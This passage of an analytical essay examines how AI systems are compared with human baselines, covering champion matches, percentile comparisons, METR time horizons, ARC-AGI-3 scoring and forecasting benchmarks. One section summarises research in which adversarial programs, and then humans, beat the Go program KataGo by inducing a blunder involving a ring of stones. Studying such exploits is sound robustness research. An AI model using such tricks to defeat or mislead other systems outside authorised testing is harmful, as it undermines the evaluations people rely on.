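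AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee looks more convincing, but a player exactly as strong as Lee would win at least four of five games against him about 19 percent of the time. A 95 percent confidence interval for AlphaGo's strength runs from about 160 Elo points below Lee to more than 900 above. Many people had expected AlphaGo to be hopelessly weaker, and the match did rule that out. Showing that it was stronger than the best human took further evidence, such as the 2017 games.

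A longer match can be much more informative than a shorter one with the same winning percentage. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see most of the opponent's pieces. Obscuro played 20 games against the player ranked first for that variant on Chess.com in August 2024. The games took place over two days, so the human could study the first ten overnight. Obscuro won 16–4, the same 80 percent as AlphaGo's 4–1. Two equal players would produce a result at least as lopsided as 16–4 only 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for 4–1. Obscuro's lead was probably between 45 and 490 rating points.

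The longest recent match was in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players move armies around a partly hidden map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that their agent won 189 games and lost 67 against the player whom the game's community regards as the best of all time. It also beat another leading player 32–18. If the players were equally good, the first result would be practically impossible. Straka and colleagues put the probability of the second at 3.2 percent, but they count only results in the AI's favour. Counting equally lopsided results in either direction doubles the probability to about 6.5 percent, slightly above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

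The Generals.io agent also finished first in all ten weekly standings during its two months on the public ranking. This is better evidence than any of the famous matches, and it is more than enough to call the agent superhuman at Generals.io. But being the best at Generals.io is less impressive than being the best at Go, because only 14,616 people or programs played ranked Generals.io games in those two months, while millions of people play Go.

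### Beating the champion without beating everyone

The Generals.io agent lost 40 of its 346 games against people with a rating below 80, although the best humans had ratings above 100. These losses do not necessarily mean the agent is flawed, because players cannot see most of the map and a weaker player can sometimes win with a lucky guess.

OpenAI Five is a system that plays the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five play each other in Dota 2, so the comparison is with the best human team rather than the best player. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none, under rules that allowed only a small fraction of the game's characters. If the two teams had been equally good, OpenAI Five would still have had a one-in-four chance of winning 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's paper on the system, reports that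 OpenAI then let the public play against it from 18 to 21 April to find out whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently.

*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) reports that OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4 percent of them. The system had just beaten the champions, yet it lost about 40 games to members of the public. OpenAI counted games that opponents abandoned as wins, so the percentage may be slightly too high. Under the Elo formula, a system rated 890 points above its opponents would lose about as often by chance, so the losses do not prove that the system had a special weakness. A weakness would show up as repeated wins by the same opponents or with the same trick.

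In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. These programs won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at settings that make it stronger than any human. They win by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. In the best-known version, the attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and captures the ring because KataGo notices the danger too late.

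Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer. The journalist Choi reports in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* that Kellin Pelrine, who worked on the research and ranked second among American amateurs, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in February 2023. Shin seems to have won differently in 2026. In the second game, Shin used a long standard opening to fill much of the board early and then protected the initial lead.

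Wang and colleagues also tested versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack, and the main weakness was still there. The attack worked on other top Go programs too, without any further training, so the problem was probably not a single bug in KataGo.

These results undermine the assumption that one number can describe a player's strength. By the Elo formula, a score of 97 percent implies a lead of about 600 points. A list based on those games alone would place the attacker far above KataGo, and therefore far above Shin, although many amateurs understand Go better than the attacker does. Elo predictions work when strength carries over from one opponent to another, but not when an opponent has searched specifically for a weakness. Grace's date of 2017 for superhuman Go relies on strength carrying over, which was a reasonable assumption because the two versions of AlphaGo that Grace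 compared were both built to play good Go.

A champion match tests a system only against the champion's style of play. Evaluators could learn more by also looking for the weakest player who can regularly beat the system. KataGo beats the world's best human, but the weakest player known to beat it regularly is an amateur.

### The moving champion

The standard set by the best living player also rises over time, partly because of AI. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) studied the world's top 20 chess players in each year from 1985 to 2021, along with the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65. It compared more than 11.6 million moves by these players and their opponents with the choices of Stockfish 16, a chess program far stronger than any human. It left out the first ten moves of each game, which strong players mostly know from study, and everything after move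 60.

The top chess players' moves mostly improved steadily over the whole period. The researchers had expected sudden improvements in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet gave players strong chess programs and huge collections of games, and in the late 2010s, when programs based on neural networks arrived. Only the juniors made a marked jump, and it came in the late 1990s. The neural-network programs had not significantly affected the best players by 2021.

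The share of moves on which the top 20 players agreed with Stockfish rose along with the rating of the best available program, with a correlation of 0.75. For the players over 65, the correlation was only 0.18. This is weak evidence that computers caused the improvement, since any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate.

The evidence from Go, which Bilalić and colleagues also summarise, is better. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues (2023) found that the quality of players' moves was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning came out in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2021) compared players who had access to such a program with players in the South Korean army who did not. Only the players with access improved significantly.

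Requiring AI to outperform the best living person therefore sets a threshold that rises as people learn from AI. The effect was small in chess, where the human rating record rose by only 31 points from Kasparov to Magnus Carlsen. It may be larger in Go, where unofficial rating estimates put Shin about level with the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee in 2016. If those estimates are right, that version would no longer clearly be superhuman, although it has not become weaker.

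A rule could avoid this by naming a fixed level, such as Kasparov's rating of 2,851. But Elo ratings are relative, so the same number can mean a different strength twenty years later. A fixed set of positions, marked by a strong program as Bilalić and colleagues did with Stockfish, would be more stable. But this works only where such a program exists, and by then AI has already passed the threshold.

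### Systems far above the champion

Once a system is far ahead of the champion, its games against people provide very little information. Stockfish 16 is rated over 3,550, about 700 points above Carlsen's 2,851 in the same comparison. By the Elo formula, Carlsen would score about 1.7 points in 100 games. Bilalić and colleagues give Stockfish a 99.9 percent chance of winning, but by the formula that would require a lead of about 1,200 points. Nobody has enough games between people and modern programs to tell which figure is more accurate.

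Suppose a developer has a program 700 rating points stronger than Carlsen and wants to know whether a new one is 800 points stronger. Carlsen's expected score per 100 games is 1.7 against a program 700 points stronger and 1.0 against one 800 points stronger. To detect that difference with the same confidence as before, he would have to play about 1,800 games against each program. If the two programs played each other instead, about 50 games would be enough.

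In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim considers how somebody in 1970 might have measured progress in computer chess by asking grandmasters to grade the computer's moves. This would have worked for decades, but by the late 1990s grandmasters did not always prefer the moves that won. A grandmaster who played against a later program could not necessarily tell whether it was slightly or vastly better than the best human.

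In March 2026, Lee Sedol exchanged several moves with a Go program that an AI agent had written in about 20 minutes. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* reported that Lee thought that no human could beat the program and that it felt stronger than AlphaGo. He may well be right, but a few moves cannot show how much stronger it is.

Programs can also be tested against each other, over many more games. Obscuro played 20 games against the top human and 1,000 against the previous best program for Fog of War chess, scoring 85.1 percent against the program. This puts its lead over the program at about 300 Elo points, give or take 30, while the estimated range for its lead over the human is more than 400 points wide. Another method is to give the human a head start and increase it until the results are even. In Go, the number of handicap stones then gives a rough measure of the gap, as in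 Shin's match.

Ratings from games between similar programs could rank them all correctly against each other and still not reveal a flaw that an amateur can exploit. The attack on KataGo, for example, also worked on other Go programs.

Outside contests, there is often no opponent to measure an AI against. Manheim's main example is medical diagnosis, where developers usually test AI against labels from human experts. If an AI finds a cancer on a scan that no expert can see, its correct answer counts as an error, so a better system can get a worse score. The mistake may become clear a year later, when the tumour has grown, but only if somebody goes back to check. Treatment is even harder to evaluate, because doctors would reject a recommendation that looked wrong and nobody would find out whether it would have worked.

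In some fields, people can check results they could not achieve themselves. A mathematician can verify a proof that no human could have found, and accident records show whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. But depending on the conditions, the results may not show how large the AI's lead is. Manheim points out that self-driving cars have to obey speed limits, so their records do not show whether they could drive safely at much higher speeds.

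Machine ratings in chess or Go can show whether a program surpasses the best human by the wide margin that Good's and Bostrom's definitions require. In medicine, an evaluator who compares AI only with expert opinion may be unable to tell whether it has surpassed the best doctor, let alone by how much.

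## Measuring against a percentile of people

A percentile standard requires knowing how well the whole population performs, though not finding its best performer. An evaluator has to choose a reference population, draw a sample from it, test those people under the same conditions as the AI and give them a reason to try hard. The evaluator can then estimate what share of the population the AI outperforms, with a margin of error. A poor choice at any of these steps can shift the estimate by tens of percentile points.

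### One score, several percentiles

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Examination, a US licensing exam for lawyers. GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out which people GPT-4 had been compared with. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. The figure does match a chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, a similar test, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

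Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time takers. Martínez therefore also compared GPT-4's score with those of other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
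| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez estimated that 62 percent of first-time candidates scored below GPT-4 and that 31 percent scored below 270, the most common pass mark. So out of every 100 candidates, 69 passed, and 31 of those 69 scored below GPT-4, which puts GPT-4 at the 45th percentile of people who passed. Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, which is the result for a score of 300.

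According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected Martínez's conclusion. The essay percentiles are the least certain, because those researchers graded the essays without the official rubric or the training that bar examiners receive. But the comparison group matters just as much on the multiple-choice half, where Martínez reproduced the original result almost exactly (75.6 percent correct, against 75.7). GPT-4's score there put it at the 95th percentile of February candidates but only the 69th percentile of people who passed.

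On the scale in "Levels of AGI", GPT-4's overall score would count as Expert when measured against the February candidates. Measured against only people who passed, it would fall just short of Competent and so rank two levels lower. For a rule about replacing lawyers, the people who passed are the better comparison group, because the lawyers people hire have passed the bar exam.

Some percentiles come from groups that people choose to join. Google DeepMind (2019) reported that AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, ranked above 99.8 percent of active players on the game's online ladder. It used the same maps and conditions as the human players. The Register (2019) put the number of players in the European region at about 90,000, so about 180 people (0.2 percent) in Europe alone could still have ranked higher than AlphaStar.

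Most adults have never played StarCraft II, so AlphaStar's percentile among all adults would be even higher. Among the top 900 players in Europe, the best 1 percent of that ladder, AlphaStar would be at only the 80th percentile, because the same 180 people would rank above it.

The Register also pointed out that AlphaStar had not played everyone on the ladder. It did not need to, because a rating can place a player among thousands of others after a limited number of games. But the final version started from an earlier version's rating and played only 90 games. By the Elo formula, 90 games against equally strong opponents give a rating that is accurate only to within about 70 points.

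### How many people a test needs

To locate the 99th percentile, a sample has to include somebody above it. A random sample of n people misses the top 1 percent with probability 0.99^n. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one such person, 0.99^n can be at most 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

or 299 people, after rounding up.

The evaluator needs the same number of people, 299, to show that an AI has passed the 99th percentile. An AI exactly at that percentile would outperform all 299 just under 5 percent of the time. If an AI does outperform all of them, the evaluator can therefore be 95 percent confident that it is above the 99th percentile. To allow for one person doing better than the AI, the evaluator needs 473 people. Estimating a percentile near the 99th to within half a point takes about 1,500 people.

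Most human baselines involve far fewer people, and evaluators often compare the AI with the best of them. On average, the best of n randomly chosen people outperforms a fraction n/(n + 1) of the population. To see why, suppose an evaluator tests n random people and then one more. Each of the n + 1 people is equally likely to be the best, so the newcomer is the best with probability 1/(n + 1), and the best of the original n outperforms the newcomer with probability n/(n + 1). The best of three people is therefore at the 75th percentile on average.

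The best of a small sample can be far from that average.

| People tested | Average percentile of the best | Range for the best in 95 percent of samples | Chance of including anyone from the top 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67th | 16th to 99th | 2% |
| 3 | 75th | 29th to 99th | 3% |
| 10 | 91st | 69th to 99.7th | 10% |
| 15 | 94th | 78th to 99.8th | 14% |
| 99 | 99th | 96th to 99.97th | 63% |
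| 299 | 99.7th | 98.8th to 99.99th | 95% |

Outperforming three random people is a very weak test, because even an AI at the 37th percentile would do so 5 percent of the time. Yet small panels are common. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, has at least two experts attempt each task, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of puzzle-like environments, has ten members of the public try each environment.

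These percentiles refer to the group from which the evaluator recruits, and they assume a random sample. An expert panel is not a random sample. If an evaluator recruits outstanding specialists, the best of three could well be above the 99th percentile of the profession. But three scores are not enough to establish that, so the evaluator needs other evidence, such as the specialists' competition records.

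Competitions can supply more people, though not always enough. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a data-science competition in which three AI coding agents ranked 9th, 10th and 11th among 29 teams. Each place therefore covers more than three percentile points. The best of 29 randomly chosen teams would be at about the 97th percentile on average, so even first place could not have shown that an agent was above the 99th percentile.

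Another option is to reuse large tests that people have already taken. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) took questions from sources such as the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and asked a language model to estimate, from the known results, what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. They then turned each share p into a difficulty level, −log_B(p). With B = 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and one that one person in 10,000 can answer is at level 4.

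Such a scale could in principle distinguish the 99th percentile from much rarer ability without testing thousands more people. Its weak point is the extrapolation, which Romero and colleagues checked by predicting a whole sample's results from those of subgroups within it. The errors were small for the best version. However, this does not test predictions about people outside all of the datasets, and school tests probably contain few questions that only one adult in 10,000 can answer.

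### Conditions and incentives

Even a large sample gives a misleading percentile if the people and the AI take the test under different conditions. People take the bar exam without books. Martínez argued that GPT-4 in effect took it open-book, because it had absorbed so much text in training.

GPT-4's percentile also depended on the prompt. When Martínez simply asked it to answer each multiple-choice question, it got 70.9 percent right and was at the 48th percentile of people who passed. With worked examples and more detailed instructions, it got 79.5 percent right and was at the 82nd. That 34-point difference is larger than the difference between its percentile among February candidates and its percentile among people who passed.

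Some human baselines now include people who have AI assistance. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI can build software agents. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and could use the coding assistant Claude Code. The AI scored below the better of the two on most tasks, but that person had AI help, so the result does not show how the AI compares with an unaided human.

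Readers often cannot check any of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests of models that work with images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people. Kevin Wei and colleagues had found similar problems in a 2025 review of human baselines. Romero and colleagues summarise these as small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, different test questions for people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty.

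The recommendations by Wei and colleagues also informed *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. It cites Wei and colleagues for the advice to calculate the necessary sample size in advance, avoid bias in recruitment, and give participants enough time and good incentives.

STREAM asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, the time and resources they had, and how the evaluators recruited and motivated them. Developers should also report the people's scores with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

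Participants' incentives affect when safety rules take effect. McCaslin and colleagues point out that people with too little time or motivation produce an artificially low baseline, which makes the AI look more dangerous than it is. A rule tied to that baseline would take effect too early, while an unusually strong panel would make it take effect too late.

STREAM only covers what developers disclose. It sets no minimum number of people and does not say which percentile the AI should be compared with. McCaslin and colleagues' example answer describes a hypothetical panel of 15 experts who each work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour plus bonuses. Before bonuses, that panel would cost up to $24,000, and testing 299 experts on the same terms would cost up to about $480,000, if that many suitable specialists were willing to take part.

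Developers' reports have fallen short even on disclosure. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 against STREAM. All three included some of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none.

### The people behind METR's time horizons

METR measures AI progress by a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The result therefore depends on which people METR times.

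*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The professionals who made them worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On the largest set of longer tasks, they worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others.

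Under the payment scheme, people could earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up on a hard task and moving on to an easier one, and only about half of the attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left out the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times. They acknowledged that this probably makes tasks look shorter than they are, and so underestimates the models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

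The people METR hires are also new to the projects they work on, which makes them slower. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix a handful of real problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One problem took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could complete in two hours. METR's standard is therefore a capable professional who is new to the project. This standard isn't tied to a stated percentile, and it is far below the best person for the job.

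If METR used maintainers' times instead, models would reach any given time horizon roughly 10 to 18 months later. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, an increase by a factor of 5 (about 2.3 doublings) takes about 10 months, and an increase by a factor of 18 (about 4.2 doublings) takes about 18 months. However, the comparison with maintainers covered very few problems, and the factor may be quite different for other work.

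The measured speed of progress depends less on who the people are. If everybody in the baseline were twice as fast, every time horizon would halve, but the time between doublings would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical spread between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could distort the doubling time as well.

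### When a test has too few hard questions

A test has a ceiling effect when even its hardest questions are too easy to tell the strongest people apart, as happened at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Percentile charts can hide differences in a similar way. The July bar exam chart that Martínez used lists every score from 350 to the maximum of 400 as "99+", so a model with 350 points and one with 390 would both be reported as above the 99th percentile.

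Adding questions to a test makes it easier to distinguish the best person from someone at the 99th percentile, but making the questions harder helps much more. Suppose the person at the 99th percentile answers 98 percent of the questions correctly and the best person answers 99 percent. The test would need about 1,100 questions for that difference to be statistically significant. If the questions were hard enough that the person at the 99th percentile got only half of them right, the best person would get about two-thirds right under the logistic model that test designers commonly use, and about 65 questions would be enough.

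Evaluators cannot avoid the problem by testing a few people and extrapolating from a bell curve. In the model answer by McCaslin and colleagues, the 15 imaginary experts score an average of 62 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 51.7 to 72.3. Those figures imply a standard deviation of nearly 19 points, so on a bell curve the 99th percentile would be about 105 percent. No expert or AI could reach that score, and a rule that used this estimate would never take effect.

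METR's tasks have a ceiling as well. In May 2026, METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks because the strongest models could already do most of them. The human baseline is also weakest for the longest tasks. METR estimated that 31 of its tasks would take a person at least eight hours, but it had measured human times for only five of them.

In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks raise the highest level of ability that can be measured, but testing a large human sample on them takes more hours of work. If 299 people each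 attempted a 40-hour task, they would work 11,960 hours, nearly five times the total for all human attempts in METR's original study.

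## Baselines built from small panels, second-best performers and groups

Testing hundreds of people is expensive and recruiting the best person alive is often impossible, so many benchmark makers test a small panel and pick one number to represent it, instead of using a percentile or best-individual standard. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on an AI system that reasons about images and games, compares the system with people on three benchmarks, each with a different kind of human baseline. The first is the median score of volunteers from an online panel of 106, the second is the average score of 16 people with at least a bachelor's degree, and the third, for ARC-AGI-3, is the median among only the players who completed a level.

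### The median player in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small puzzle games, each with several levels. Players see a grid of coloured cells and get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and goal by trying things. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public took part in tests in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and had one attempt at each game. A game entered the benchmark only if at least two people completed it.

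An AI's score depends on how many actions it needs. For each level that it completes,

level score = (h/a)²

where h is the human baseline for that level and a is the number of actions the AI took. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. A level it fails scores zero. Later levels count for more, so the last level of a five-level game provides a third of the game's score.

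At the launch in March 2026, the baseline h was the second-best result among ten players, and no level could score above 100 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April, ARC Prize changed h to the median player's result and raised the cap on each level to 115 percent. One reason was that on at least one level, an early choice that players had no way to judge could put the lowest action count out of reach. The other was that a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100 percent overall, because beating it earned no extra credit.

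Luck alone can lower an AI's score against a second-best baseline. Suppose ten players are equally good, but their action counts vary by chance with a standard deviation of 20 percent. The second-best of the ten will typically use about 20 percent fewer actions than the average. An equally good AI that takes the average number of actions would then score 0.8², or 64 percent.

ARC Prize found that the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. Leading models were then scoring below 1 percent because they failed most levels, and a failed level scores zero under either baseline. The choice of baseline matters much more for a model that completes levels about as efficiently as people. If the second-best player takes 20 actions, the median player 30 and the AI 25, the AI gets 64 percent under the old rule and the maximum under the new one.

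On the hardest levels, the baseline often did not change. The median covers only the players who completed the level, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* specifies the slower of the two middle players when an even number completed it. If two or three people complete a level, the median player is therefore the second-best, as before. In 5 of the 25 public games, only two or three people reached the end, so the "median player" on the final level is the second-best of 10 to 14 people.

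In ARC Prize's released data, players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. The median player among those who completed a final level is therefore ahead of roughly 80 percent of those who tried the game. On a level that everybody completes, the median player is close to the middle of the whole group. A model that exactly matches the baseline on every level can thus be at the 50th percentile on one level and the 80th on another.

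The pseudonymous forum writer momom2 objected to the headline comparison, in which humans could solve 100 percent of the games and AI scored below 1 percent. The first figure means that each game was completed by at least two people, while the second measures efficiency. momom2 estimated that an average person would score between 40 and 80 percent. The completion rate of 42 percent supports the claim that an average person would score below 100 percent, since nobody can get full marks for an unfinished game. Similarly, for ARC-AGI-3's predecessor, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates that the average participant solved at most 53 percent of the tasks, although people had collectively solved all of them.

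momom2 also complained that the score cannot measure superhuman play. An AI gets the maximum for a level once it uses about 7 percent fewer actions than the baseline, so using half as many earns nothing more. That is a real limitation. But momom2's description of the benchmark as close to a yes-or-no test of matching the best human goes too far, because on most levels the baseline is well below the best player.

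ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median player on 96.0 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. These figures come from a setup that preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Its best score was 99.9 percent in that setup and 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only its own written notes. This 37-point difference is far larger than the half-point effect of changing the human baseline.

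Comparing AI with the best player requires individual results, which ARC Prize has released for the public games. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) ranks AI and human attempts at each of those 25 games by levels completed and then by number of actions. The paper's agent system matched or beat the best human attempt on all 25 games when running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and on 22 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both versions officially scored 100 percent, even though the Opus 5 version used 14.5 percent fewer actions.

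This is still far from the best-individual standard. The best human attempt at each game comes from a group of 10 to 54 members of the public, and the best of ten random people is only at about the 91st percentile on average. The conditions also favoured the AI. Lehmann and colleagues developed the system on five of the 25 games, and it could write and run programs, while the people had no scratch pad. The public games are easier than the private ones, and *ARC-AGI-3* rules out using them for official results.

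### Teams of mathematicians

FrontierMath is a set of 300 mathematics problems. The easiest are at advanced undergraduate level, and the hardest challenge even winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 contest at MIT that provided a human baseline. About forty outstanding undergraduates and subject specialists formed eight teams, which had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI.

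The strongest AI system on FrontierMath at the time was OpenAI's o4-mini-medium. It solved 5 of the 23 problems, or 22 percent.

| Human result | Problems solved | Position of the model at 22 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest team score | 13% | Ahead |
| Average team score | 19% | Ahead |
| Highest team score | 26% | Behind by one problem |
| All eight teams combined | 35% | Behind by three problems |

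The same score therefore supports both the claim that AI had overtaken teams of mathematicians and the claim that it had not. The first three rows differ very little. With only 23 problems, a score of 22 percent has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the contest could not show whether the model was really better than the average team or worse than the best one.

The combined figure counts a problem as solved if at least one team solved it. Epoch AI considers this too generous to the humans, because it gives them eight attempts at each problem while the model had one. The average, however, is probably too low, because sixteen of the problems needed advanced knowledge of one of four subjects and no team had a specialist in all four. Epoch AI estimates human performance in the contest at between 20 and 30 percent, a range that includes the model's score.

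Estimating a baseline for the full benchmark is even harder, because the contest had a larger share of difficult problems. Adjusting for this gives 30 percent for the average team and 52 percent for all the teams combined. The same adjustment predicts a score of 37 percent for the model on the full benchmark, but the model scored 19 percent. Epoch AI therefore doubts the adjustment, though it still suggests 30 to 50 percent as the most informative range.

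None of these figures measures one person's performance. A mathematician working alone would probably have solved fewer problems than a team with several specialities, so beating the average team may be harder than beating most of its members. Models have become far better at mathematics since 2025, so the contest no longer reflects AI's current ability. Anyone who uses it as a baseline still has to choose among 19, 26 and 35 percent.

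### Superforecasters, alone and together

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have ranked at the top of forecasting tournaments. Both answer questions about future events, such as whether a conflict will cause a certain number of casualties by a certain date. Each round has 250 "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites and 250 "dataset questions" about figures such as share prices. The two halves count equally, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

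In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It gives a p-value of 0.41 for the hypothesis that the top AI system, from the company Cassi AI, and the superforecasters are equally accurate, and values of 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these differences is statistically significant, but this does not show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. On market questions, Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI had done before.

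The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions have since resolved. To compare them with systems that answered later questions, ForecastBench measures both against the market price. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. The superforecasters' median forecast averaged 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, an advantage of 0.0173 for the superforecasters. Cassi's system had an advantage of 0.0220 over the market on the questions it answered.

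The published scores are harder to interpret. ForecastBench converts each result to an index,

index = 100 × (1 − √(C − advantage))

where C is the market's average Brier score over all the questions. As new questions resolve, C changes. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported in April 2026 that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points even though their forecasts had not changed, because C had risen by 37 percent. On the August scale, the leading AI from April would have scored only about 72, so AI had improved by nearly five points, not by the 0.8 that the published scores suggest.

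Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Not So Fast* objects mainly that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline dates from 2024. It also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. It cites randomised trials in which teams consistently outperformed individuals.

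The age of the baseline could bias the result in either direction. If superforecasters have improved since 2024, for example by using AI, the comparison overstates how well AI systems do against them. But if market prices have become more accurate, an AI in 2026 has to forecast better to get the same advantage over the market. The effect of teamwork is clearer, because a team that discussed its forecasts would presumably have been harder to beat.

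Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus found that the superforecasters had seen the market prices too, and that a forecaster who submitted those prices unchanged would have an index of 70.9. Three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than that. Cassi's system scored 5.7 points higher and the superforecasters 4.7 points higher, so neither had simply copied the prices. But after Dominus corrected for having tested 527 entries, none of them demonstrably beat the market price.

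A commenter on a Forecasting Research Institute announcement made the opposite complaint, that the human baseline is unfairly strong. The median of a crowd is usually more accurate than any particular member, so the commenter thought a single AI should be compared with a single superforecaster.

The effect can be large. Suppose each superforecaster's probability includes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. That error adds 0.1², or 0.01, to an individual's expected Brier score, and taking the median of 39 forecasts removes about 96 percent of the addition. A single superforecaster would not get this reduction, and so would lose more than half of the group's 0.0173 advantage over the market.

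Both complaints can be right, because the median forecast of 39 people who worked alone is probably harder to beat than a typical superforecaster and easier to beat than a team whose members can talk to each other. It does not show how well the best superforecaster would do.

A more recent contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids several of these problems because people and AI systems answered the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is practically a tie (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 points in spring 2026. Good Judgment's remark that the professionals were winning every quarter "by a large margin" was therefore already out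 of date in July 2026.

The individual ranking was less close, with four of the ten professionals doing better than every AI system. AI had therefore caught up with a group of strong forecasters but not with the best individuals in it.

The Metaculus Cup gave a different result. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that an AI system led the summer contest with 661 points, while the best human had 621. AI systems held five of the top ten places. The contest was still running, and one leaderboard is limited evidence because luck affects who comes first. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) nevertheless concluded that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The Metaculus results are stronger evidence that AI forecasters equal top humans than that they beat them.

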